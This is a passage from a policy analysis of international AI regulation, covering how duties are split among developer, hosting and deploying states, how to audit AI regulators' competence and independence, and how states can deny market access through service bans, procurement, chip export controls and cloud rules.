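Under the control rule, both A and C would probably test how the model handles hidden instructions. This overlap is useful because the two regulators may notice different faults. The danger is that the developer assumes any sensible firm would ask before making a payment, while the firm assumes the developer has fixed the weakness. Each could still pass its own regulator's inspection.

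The control rule also depends on regulators sharing information across borders. If C's regulator does not pass on the shopkeeper's complaint, A will not know to order a repair, and every other product built on the model will stay exposed. Few governments seem ready for this. Qiao and colleagues assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

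The control rule is still the best basis for testing, security and recall, provided that states must pass on incident reports. Liability would work better under a rule that let the shopkeeper recover the full loss from the firm in D's courts and let the firm then claim a share from the developer. The two companies, which hold the evidence, would have to argue about fault without involving the shopkeeper. Aviation also separates compensation from safety oversight. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the family of a passenger who dies in a crash can often sue the airline in the passenger's home country, even if another state certified the airline.

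An import ban would need an equally clear rule. If B is the only uncertified state in the chain, a developer rule would allow the assistant, but a control rule could ban it because nobody has certified the oversight of the data centres.

### How current law divides the work

The European Union mainly follows a market rule. Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers if people use their systems' output in the EU.

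Suppose D is Portugal and the other three countries are outside the EU. The firm in C is the provider of the assistant. The developer in A is generally the provider of the model, even if it dealt only with the firm in C. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, the firm in C becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded this use. The developer can therefore move a legal duty from A to C, much as governments do under Article 83 *bis*, but without either government's consent or a public register. The company that rents out servers in B is not on the Act's list unless it also plays another role, such as distributor.

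Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials someone in the EU to contact, but the representative works for the company it is checking and cannot repair or shut down a model in the developer's home country.

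The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 54 unchanged. Friedl (2025) explains that foreign providers of high-risk AI systems also need representatives, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The bill-paying assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case the firm in C needs no representative for it, even though it was the firm that let the assistant pay without asking.

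The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. In the shopkeeper's case, different companies made the model and the assistant, so the AI Office would supervise the model and Portugal's authorities would supervise the assistant. If the model's developer had itself sold the assistant, the AI Office would supervise both. It could enter the developer's premises only inside the EU, but it could demand access to the system from abroad and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day.

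Incident reports may not reach the country where the harm occurred. When the AI Office receives one about a high-risk system it supervises, the new rules require it to inform the member state where the provider or its representative is based. If the representative were in Ireland and the victim in Portugal, the Office would have to inform Ireland.

EU liability law would not help the shopkeeper much either. New rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 let people claim for harm from defective software, and if the maker is outside the EU, they can claim from the importer or authorised representative. But these rules cover injury and damage to property or data, not purely financial losses, so the shopkeeper would have to claim under contract or other national law.

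China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that supplies a model through a programming interface can count as a provider, so the measures could cover both the developer in A and the firm in C. Providers must stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it.

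The Chinese measures do not cover a developer in China that serves only foreign customers. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, because its duties apply to providers only if they supply the EU market or their systems are used there. In aviation, by contrast, a state of registry is responsible for its aircraft even if they never fly in that state. An international certifier would need to check that a state's law covers exports, or importing countries would learn very little from its certificate.

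US state laws come closer to covering exports because they often focus on the developer. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Because many leading developers are based there, California acts as a state of development for much of the world. But its law targets catastrophic risks, so a €40,000 theft would not count as a critical incident. In 2025, New York's legislature defined the scope of its RAISE Act differently, to cover frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

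These laws overlap heavily for a company that sells worldwide. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analysed more than 40 laws, standards and other documents and found that a single AI decision can break several rules at once, with a separate penalty for each. Even with several regulators involved, the shopkeeper could still find that none of them handles the complaint.

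### Models that are hard to assign

A firm may change a released model so much that the original developer can no longer answer for it. In aviation, a company needs approval to make a major change to an aircraft's design, even if it did not build the aircraft. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the amended article will require the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty will achieve little if every provider adds this prohibition to its contracts.

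The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold would miss many dangerous changes, since a developer can remove a model's safeguards with far less.

An open-weight model may have no continuing operator, because its developer can publish it and then close down while others keep running copies. The EU exempts the developers of qualifying open models from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, the EU expects providers that keep control through a website to follow up on misuse. Its expectations of other providers depend partly on how they released the system, according to the European Union's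 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This is realistic because no developer can recall a downloaded file, but it lets a developer shed later duties by giving up control. The state of development therefore has to do its testing before publication. After that, each state can deal only with the copies on its own territory.

Aviation has a similar problem when an aircraft's manufacturer no longer exists. European regulators call such aircraft "orphans" and can limit how their owners fly them. Regulators can do this because a register shows who owns each aircraft, but no such register exists for downloaded models.

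Training may also take place in several countries. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations, divided equally between data centres in three states. If each state counted only the computing on its own territory, each would count 4 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for presuming systemic risk. One state therefore has to add up the total. The best choice is probably the state from which the company directs the training. This would often be its principal place of business, the test that Article 83 *bis* uses for airlines. The state of the company's legal address would be a poor choice because the company may have little more than a mailbox there.

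A developer may also keep its most capable model for internal use. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and China's measures exempt organisations that offer nothing to the public, but California requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the states of development and hosting can inspect such a model, and an import ban does not affect it because the developer does not export it.

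## How to judge whether an AI regulator is competent and independent

An importing country can't inspect a model that a foreign developer keeps on its own servers, so it has to trust the regulator in the developer's country. An international certifier would therefore need to tell a capable regulator from one that exists in little more than name. ICAO's eight critical elements of safety oversight are a good starting point for making that distinction.

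### Eight tests for an AI regulator

| Element | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Sign that compliance exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law in force that lets officials demand records, test unreleased models and halt a release | A later rule exempts most of the companies the law was meant to cover |
| 2. Regulations | Written rules on what to test and what to report, with the date of the last revision | The rules repeat the law's general phrases, or set a threshold that no current model reaches |
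| 3. State system | A multi-year budget and accounts showing that the agency spent it | Several agencies share the task, and each refers complaints to another |
| 4. Qualified staff | Technical backgrounds, training records, vacancies and pay | Most technical posts are empty, or consultants who also work for developers fill them |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Test suites, secure computers and instructions that define a failing result | A checklist asks only whether the developer has a safety policy |
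| 6. Approvals | Complete files on recent decisions, including refusals and conditions | The files copy the developer's summary, and no application has ever failed |
| 7. Surveillance | Unannounced inspections, and new tests after a model changes | The agency last examined the model before its release |
| 8. Resolution of problems | A dated trail from each serious finding to a repair that somebody retested | The agency closes a finding as soon as the company promises to fix it |

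Approvals need the most adapting, because many AI laws require no licence. The EU, for example, does not license general-purpose models. A developer notifies the European Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk. The developer may argue that the model poses no such risk, and an auditor would check how often officials accepted that argument without testing the model.

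Following single cases through the whole system would also help, because one case could reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in separate scores for the eight elements. ICAO's *Critical Elements of a State's Safety Oversight System* (2011), a training module, links the quality of a regulator's staff to its licensing, its surveillance and its handling of safety problems. Suppose a chatbot gave somebody usable advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The auditor would ask when the agency heard about it, whether the official who examined it knew any biology, what the developer changed and who checked the change.

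The table mixes three questions that an auditor should answer separately: whether the law exists, whether the agency can apply it, and whether it changes what developers do. The auditor can answer the first by reading the legislation and regulations. Budgets, staff and tools show whether the agency could apply the law, and approvals, inspections and penalties show whether it does. But an agency could carry out fifty inspections a year without changing what any developer does. To answer the third question, the auditor needs evidence from developers, such as a postponed release or a retrained model, and letters showing that the regulator intervened before the developer made the change.

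### Why laws and results need separate scores

The anti-money-laundering body FATF already rates a country's laws and its results separately. FATF (2022) calls the rating for laws "technical compliance" with its 40 recommendations, and the rating for results "effectiveness". Assessors from other member countries carry out the evaluations, and the current round should take six years.

Even a "moderate" rating on FATF's effectiveness scale means a country needs major improvements, according to a guide from the Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator. FATF also leaves it to each government to demonstrate that its action works.

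Marks for compliance and effectiveness can differ widely. About three-quarters of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, but 97 per cent of 120 assessed countries had only low to moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering in the private sector, according to FST, a trade publication. Pakistan fully or largely met 38 of the 40 recommendations, Dawn reported, yet assessors still had to verify its progress on site before it could leave the grey list.

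An auditor who checks only whether a country has a law can miss that the law has lost most of its effect, as happened recently in the United States. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to expose the owners of anonymous shell companies, and tens of millions of companies had to start reporting in 2024. The US Treasury suspended the requirement for domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

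AI needs the same split because a single average can conceal an agency that does almost nothing. Imagine a regulator that scores 100 per cent on the five elements a state sets up and 20 per cent on approvals, surveillance and resolution. If each element counts equally, its average is:

**(5 × 100 + 3 × 20) ÷ 8 = 70 per cent**

That is slightly above the world average for aviation regulators. New AI agencies are likely to have this kind of profile to a greater degree than aviation regulators do.

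In AI, effectiveness is harder to measure than compliance, partly because the worst harms are rare. A year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a regulator is effective. Better measures would use events that happen often enough to count. One is the share of serious incidents that the agency learned about from the developer before the press reported them. Another is the share of dangerous faults that developers repaired before release, although a careful developer might have repaired them without a regulator. Assessors would have to use their judgement, and publishing their reasons would let others check it.

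### What independence looks like

Officials who give in to a company or a minister seldom write it down. An auditor can instead check the conditions that make giving in more likely:

- Can the agency refuse or halt a release on its own authority, or does a minister have to agree?
- Does it have several years of secure funding, or could somebody cut its budget after an unwelcome decision?
- Does its head serve a fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct?
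- Does a different part of the government promote the AI industry?
- Must officials wait before joining a company they supervised, and must recruits stay out of decisions about former employers?
- Can the agency test a model itself, with its own staff and computers?

Until 1996, the FAA had a legal duty to promote air travel as well as regulate it. Congress removed the promotional duty after the crash of ValuJet flight 592, but the agency still relied too heavily on Boeing. Removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry therefore isn't enough to ensure its independence.

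An AI regulator may need independence from ministers as much as from companies. A government may be a developer's largest customer, or may regard the developer as essential to competing with a rival power, and could then press the regulator to approve a model. But complete insulation would be a mistake, because an agency that can stop a product worth billions should have to defend its decisions in court.

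### The shortage of experts

Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the companies that build these models compete to hire them. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 40 per cent of the countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, and attributed the uneven progress partly to the need for specialist teams and sustained investment.

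This shortage makes the rules on changing jobs hard to set. A two-year ban on joining a developer after leaving the agency protects the agency's decisions, but it could also deter the best candidates from applying. Britain's AI Security Institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They brought expertise it could hardly have found elsewhere, but they had also worked for companies whose models it tests. A reasonable compromise is a short waiting period, a longer ban on handling matters that involve a former employer, and salaries above the normal civil service scale. Small countries could also pool their inspectors, as the Eastern Caribbean states do in aviation.

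Even a well-staffed agency will rely on developers for many tests. Under a useful ICAO rule, an aviation authority's surveillance must also cover the people who carry out oversight on its behalf, so a regulator that delegates testing still has to supervise the testers.

An AI regulator can check a developer's test results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer submits 200 results, 10 of which are wrong. If the regulator repeats 20 of the tests, it has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one wrong result. If it repeats 40, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. This takes far less work than repeating every test, and the developer can't know in advance which results officials will check.

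Sampling the developer's tests won't show the regulator what the developer didn't test. The regulator therefore needs some tests of its own that the developer hasn't seen, and access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Without that access, it may learn only that a filter blocked the obvious requests.

### Four regulators in late 2026

Of the four main cases, the EU and China have bodies that can regulate developers, while the bodies in the UK and the US federal government test models and give advice.

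| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop a release or service | Yes, through the Commission | No | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| Parent body | European Commission | Technology ministry | Commerce Department | Communist Party and central government |
| Parent body also promotes AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
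| Testing | Its own evaluations or outside experts | Its own, with developers' consent | Its own, with developers' consent | Mostly developers' assessments, with official checks |

**The EU AI Office** has the clearest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, can evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge their effect.

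The Office is weaker on independence. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but it defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, which also funds efforts to make European AI companies more competitive. EU staff rules offer some protection against conflicts of interest. Former officials must report any job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid jobs that conflict with its interests. A panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers can also alert the Office to dangerous models.

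**The UK AI Security Institute** has shown that it can test advanced models. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, as Qiao and colleagues note. But the government created it as a research body inside the technology ministry, and developers give it access by agreement. If it found a serious danger, it could warn ministers and the company but could not stop the release. An international certifier should rate it highly for staff and tools but give it no credit for approvals or penalties.

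**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is part of the government's standards agency and also works by agreement with developers. Its history shows how insecure a body without a statutory basis can be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 presidential order that rescinded earlier AI directives and made removing regulatory barriers a national policy. That June the government renamed the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it its present, more commercial role. Federal memoranda assign AI responsibilities to government agencies, but mainly for the government's own use of AI.

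US states hold the main American powers to enforce frontier AI safety. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's frontier AI law, but the law gives officials no power to approve or refuse a model.

Congress may change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would ask of developers:

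- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

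Any of the three proposals would fill the largest gap in US oversight by giving the federal government the power to halt a release. All three would also put the regulator in a department whose job includes promoting American business. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials might have to defend a decision to block a model without a binding standard to cite. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would see much more than occasional visitors would, but they would work every day beside the people they supervise, so the agency would need to rotate them.

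**The Cyberspace Administration of China** has the longest record of using its powers before AI services are released. It publishes lists of publicly available services that have passed the required security assessment and registered. Qiao and colleagues list newer Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, on chatbots that imitate people and on AI agents.

Its record is good evidence that a regulator can change what developers release, but weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, because much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. The agency is the office of a Communist Party commission, so it is not independent of the country's leaders. A foreign government could reasonably trust it to stop a model those leaders consider harmful, but be less confident that it would stop one they want.

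### What the 2026 indexes measure

No international body audits AI regulators in this way, but several research groups score countries from public documents. In the broadest comparison, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 135 countries a score out of 100. Its five dimensions, which include trust and safety, labour, and the government's own use of AI, are weighted equally. Within each dimension, policy counts for 60 per cent, wider national conditions for 30 and the work of civil society for 10. A country loses points if its government uses AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

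The index's average score was about 35. Where a country had a policy on one of the index's topics, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement their policies, while 28 had an independent oversight body, which is much harder to set up because it must be able to refuse a minister.

The index is not meant to show who can regulate frontier AI, and it is a poor guide to that. Its data end in September 2025, before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Its weights are also odd for this purpose. A country's policy on AI safety and security determines 3 per cent of its score before any penalty (a quarter of 60 per cent of a fifth), the same as its share of low-carbon energy. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government responsible for serious abuses can still score relatively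 well.

The assessment by Qiao and colleagues is closer to an audit. It sorts 130 yes-or-no facts into 22 indicators across six dimensions, and grades each country on each indicator from S, the highest, down to D. For several indicators, a top grade requires both a rule and proof of action since 2024. To earn an S or an A for controlling deployment, for example, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system. About a fifth of the 24 countries reached that level, compared with about two-thirds for setting standards.

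Some of its other grades are generous. A country can earn an A for its laws with one binding AI rule for a single sector and one official investigation of an AI product. None of the 130 facts concerns how a regulator's head can lose the job, whether officials may move to companies they supervised, or whether the regulator also promotes the industry. The researchers relied on public information and warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it.

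Giving a country credit just for having an institution is a more basic mistake. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores the status of each country's AI regulatory body. It awards five points to a country that has only announced a body and the full ten for a founding AI safety institute, so an institute that cannot issue orders could earn full marks as a regulator.

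### Who would fail a leading state

Some of these indexes avoid giving any country a low score, although doing so would carry little risk for their publishers. Qiao and colleagues publish no overall scores or rankings and say that readers should not treat their findings as a judgement on any country. Their contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which are among the companies that AI regulators supervise. A centre hosted by Fudan University in Shanghai published a ranking in July 2026 that put China second behind the United States, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The ranking may be fair, but a foreign government would be unlikely to accept it as proof of China's competence, and China would be equally unlikely to accept an American one.

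FATF offers some hope that an official body can do better. Its assessors visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). FATF and two regional bodies concluded that the country was falling short (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). They gave it the lowest effectiveness rating for the transparency of company ownership and placed it in "enhanced follow-up", which means closer monitoring (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). This took some courage, because the United States is a founding member of FATF and its most powerful one.

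The punishment was mild, however. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported in October that FATF calls for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, and asks for extra checks on dealings with Burma. Assessors can probably be frank about the United States partly because a bad rating does not cut American banks off from the rest of the world. The IAIO's officials would lose that freedom if their findings triggered trade bans.

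Trager and colleagues recommend designing the IAIO's board so that states cannot use it for political ends. The IAIO could also let its auditors publish their marks and evidence before the board votes on certification. The board could still overrule them to protect a powerful member, but it would have to do so in public. A bad mark would also be harder to dismiss as a rival's work if the auditors came from several countries, including some without frontier developers.

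An auditor could make some findings without anyone's cooperation. For example, an auditor can establish from public law that the United States has no federal body able to refuse a frontier model. Judging whether a regulator changes what developers do depends more on cooperation, because the best evidence is in confidential files that a leading state could decline to share. If it does, the certifier should follow ICAO's practice and mark the question "not satisfactory", since a state that could pass by withholding its files would have little reason to share them.

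## Ways to deny market access to AI from uncertified states

AI can enter a country as an app, a connection to a foreign server, a downloaded file or a machine part designed with it, whereas an aircraft has to arrive at an airport. A government that wants to keep out AI from an uncertified state needs a different measure for each route. The government can also refuse to supply what that state needs to build AI.

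### Banning sales and blocking services

The simplest measure is a ban on sale, under which the importing state fines companies that offer its residents AI from an uncertified state. Regulators can spot most breaches through advertisements, complaints and test purchases. The ban works well against a developer with offices, bank accounts or large customers in the country, but poorly against one that runs a free service from abroad and has no assets or revenue there.

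If a developer ignores the ban, the state can order internet providers to block the developer's website and its programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. A company can also bypass the block without telling its customers, by sending their requests to a server in a certified state that passes them on to the banned model.

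Governments can also ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their national stores. Removal can take effect within days, but the website and copies already on people's phones may keep working.

Italy provided early evidence of how users respond to losing access. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off Italian users of ChatGPT for four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose. Programmers are unusually good at evading blocks, so a ban probably reduces use by casual users much more, but criminals who want a model without safeguards have at least as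 much motivation to evade a ban as programmers do.

Blocking the interface also harms domestic companies that have built products on the banned model, because those products stop working.

### The restrictions on DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became widely popular in January 2025, and several governments restricted its app within weeks.

| Place | Legal ground | Scope | What followed |
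|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Data protection | Processing of Italian users' data | The app left the Italian stores, though the website stayed reachable at first |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Data protection | New downloads | The app returned in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms |
| Berlin, June 2025 | Data transfers to China | A notice to Apple and Google that the app was illegal | The two companies had to decide whether to remove it |
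| Australia, February 2025 | Government security | Federal government systems and devices | The public could still use it |

There are few reliable figures for use before and after these restrictions, but most of the measures were too narrow to stop people from using DeepSeek. South Koreans who already had the app, for example, could keep it. The South Korean case is still encouraging because DeepSeek changed its terms to get back into the store, much as an airline corrects its faults to get off a ban list.

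The restrictions covered DeepSeek's service but not its model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud in the same week that Italy acted. Restricting only the service made sense for privacy, because people could use R1 on Microsoft's cloud without sending their data to China. A certification regime would instead be concerned with safety, and if R1 was unsafe because China had supervised its developer badly, it was equally unsafe on Microsoft's servers.

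None of these governments based its decision on how well China regulates AI. The closest equivalent in current law is the EU's data protection "adequacy" decisions. The European Commission examines another country's privacy law and enforcement, and if it finds them adequate, companies may send personal data there freely. Fewer than twenty jurisdictions have passed. Companies elsewhere can still receive the data if they provide their own safeguards, but Berlin's regulator found that DeepSeek had not done so. The EU therefore already certifies jurisdictions in a digital market, but the certification applies to the country receiving the data, regardless of where the model was developed.

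### Public procurement

A government can act faster as a customer than as a regulator. It can refuse to buy AI from uncertified states and write the same condition into its suppliers' contracts. Auditors can then inspect a supplier's records, whereas customs officers seldom have the right to inspect a foreign factory's. If the excluded model was the best one available, the government pays more or gets a worse product.

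A procurement ban covers only what the government buys, though some suppliers will drop an uncertified model altogether to avoid maintaining two versions of their product. It is the easiest measure to defend under trade law because the main rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) largely exempt government purchases. A separate agreement on procurement binds only the governments that have joined it, and China is not one of them.

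### Goods designed with uncertified AI

Trager and colleagues would go much further and keep out any product whose supply chain used AI from an uncertified state. Suppose Turkey is certified, but an engineer at a Turkish factory uses a model from an uncertified state to shape the blades of pump impellers. France would then have to bar imports of those impellers.

French customs officers inspecting an imported impeller see its invoice, tariff code and country of origin. They can measure it and test its alloy, but they can't tell whether an AI designed it, because a person could have drawn the same part. Any evidence is at the factory, such as a subscription, a payment or a log of connections to the model's server. If an engineer there ran an open-weight model on an office computer, the only evidence may be a file that takes seconds to delete.

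A provenance record, which travels with a design file and lists the tools used to make it, could help a little. The operator of a certified model could sign each entry cryptographically, so that an inspector could tell if anybody had altered it. The record would show that the factory used a certified model, but not that the engineer used no other. The engineer could ask the banned model for a shape and redraw it in ordinary design software, and the record would not list the banned model.

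The other option is a declaration. Each supplier states that it used no uncertified AI, and the importer collects the statements and faces a penalty if they are false. Suppose a machine contains parts from 100 suppliers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of employing somebody who used a banned model without telling anyone. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one declaration is false is:

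**1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent**

An honest importer would therefore be wrong more often than right. The state could be fairer and punish only importers who knew or should have known about the breach, but then most breaches would go unpunished.

The United States has tried something similar with forced labour. Since June 2022 its customs officers have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Officers can test cotton for chemical traces of where it grew, but with AI they would have only paperwork, which every manufacturer would have to produce, including those that use no AI. Few governments look ready to check it. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for data governance, supply-chain security and open-source AI, which they graded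 together.

A ban on products that contain AI from uncertified states would be more workable. If a car or a hospital scanner runs a model, an inspector can examine its software and watch which servers it contacts. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule of this kind for internet-connected cars. The rule bars certain software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027, and requires manufacturers to submit declarations.

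The origin of a model can be unclear. In March 2026 users discovered that a coding model from the American company Cursor was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this. An import ban would need a rule for whether further training in a certified state makes a model from an uncertified state certified.

### Chips and the machines that make them

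Governments can also refuse to supply an uncertified state. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold, because a few companies design and make nearly all of them. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. It did so for national security reasons rather than because of poor AI regulation, but its experience still shows how well the method works.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres or cloud companies, so Nvidia may never deal with the final owner.

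Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit in late 2025 in which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors look in some boxes.

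Most chip smuggling probably goes undetected, so any total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legal channels, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each sold. The combined estimate was that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators detect, and Epoch AI assumed anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

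Other evidence also suggests that chips are being smuggled into China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, since importers often record where goods were made and exporters often record where they are going next. The chips are sold openly inside China because selling them there is legal. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces.

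The controls still have a large effect. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 9 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

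For a certification regime, however, the total matters less than whether a single leak could supply enough chips to train a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimated that Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If they had all reached one data centre and run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could have performed 10^26 operations in about 26 days. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that.

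Enforcement is improving. American prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors detained people in a related case, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). Grunewald notes that the servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went to a Bangkok firm and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred. An exporter could have noticed that before shipping. Nvidia has also developed Fleet Intelligence, a tool to help locate its chips, though such a tool is useful only while the machine is online and its owner cannot switch the tool off.

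Chip-making machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the commercial machines that print the most advanced chips. Each is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running. Refusing to sell these machines to a state is effective but slow, because the state can keep using the chips and older machines it already has. It also gives the state a strong reason to develop its own. Most uncertified states would not be affected, since they have no advanced chip factories.

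Only a few governments can use either method, and they bear most of the cost. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of one Nvidia chip, the H20, before the United States restricted its export in April 2025. When the United States lifted the restriction that July, China limited imports of the chip, so allowing exports again was not enough to restore the trade as a reward.

### Cloud computing

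A developer that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

In November 2026, the United States issued a rule that is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments of chips, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in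 China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a measure on which an H100 scores about 15,800, or roughly 760 H100s. That is close to the 1,000 chips in the IAIO's sample rule for data centres. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder for a customer to stay below the threshold by splitting its work between them.

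Cloud computing has a big advantage as a way to enforce certification because the supplier can withdraw it. If a state lost its certificate, data centres abroad could cut off its developers the same day, whereas chips already delivered would keep working for years. Data-centre operators also see how much computing each customer uses, but they may not know who the customer is, since a developer can rent through a shell company in a certified state. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce even its existing policies, the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

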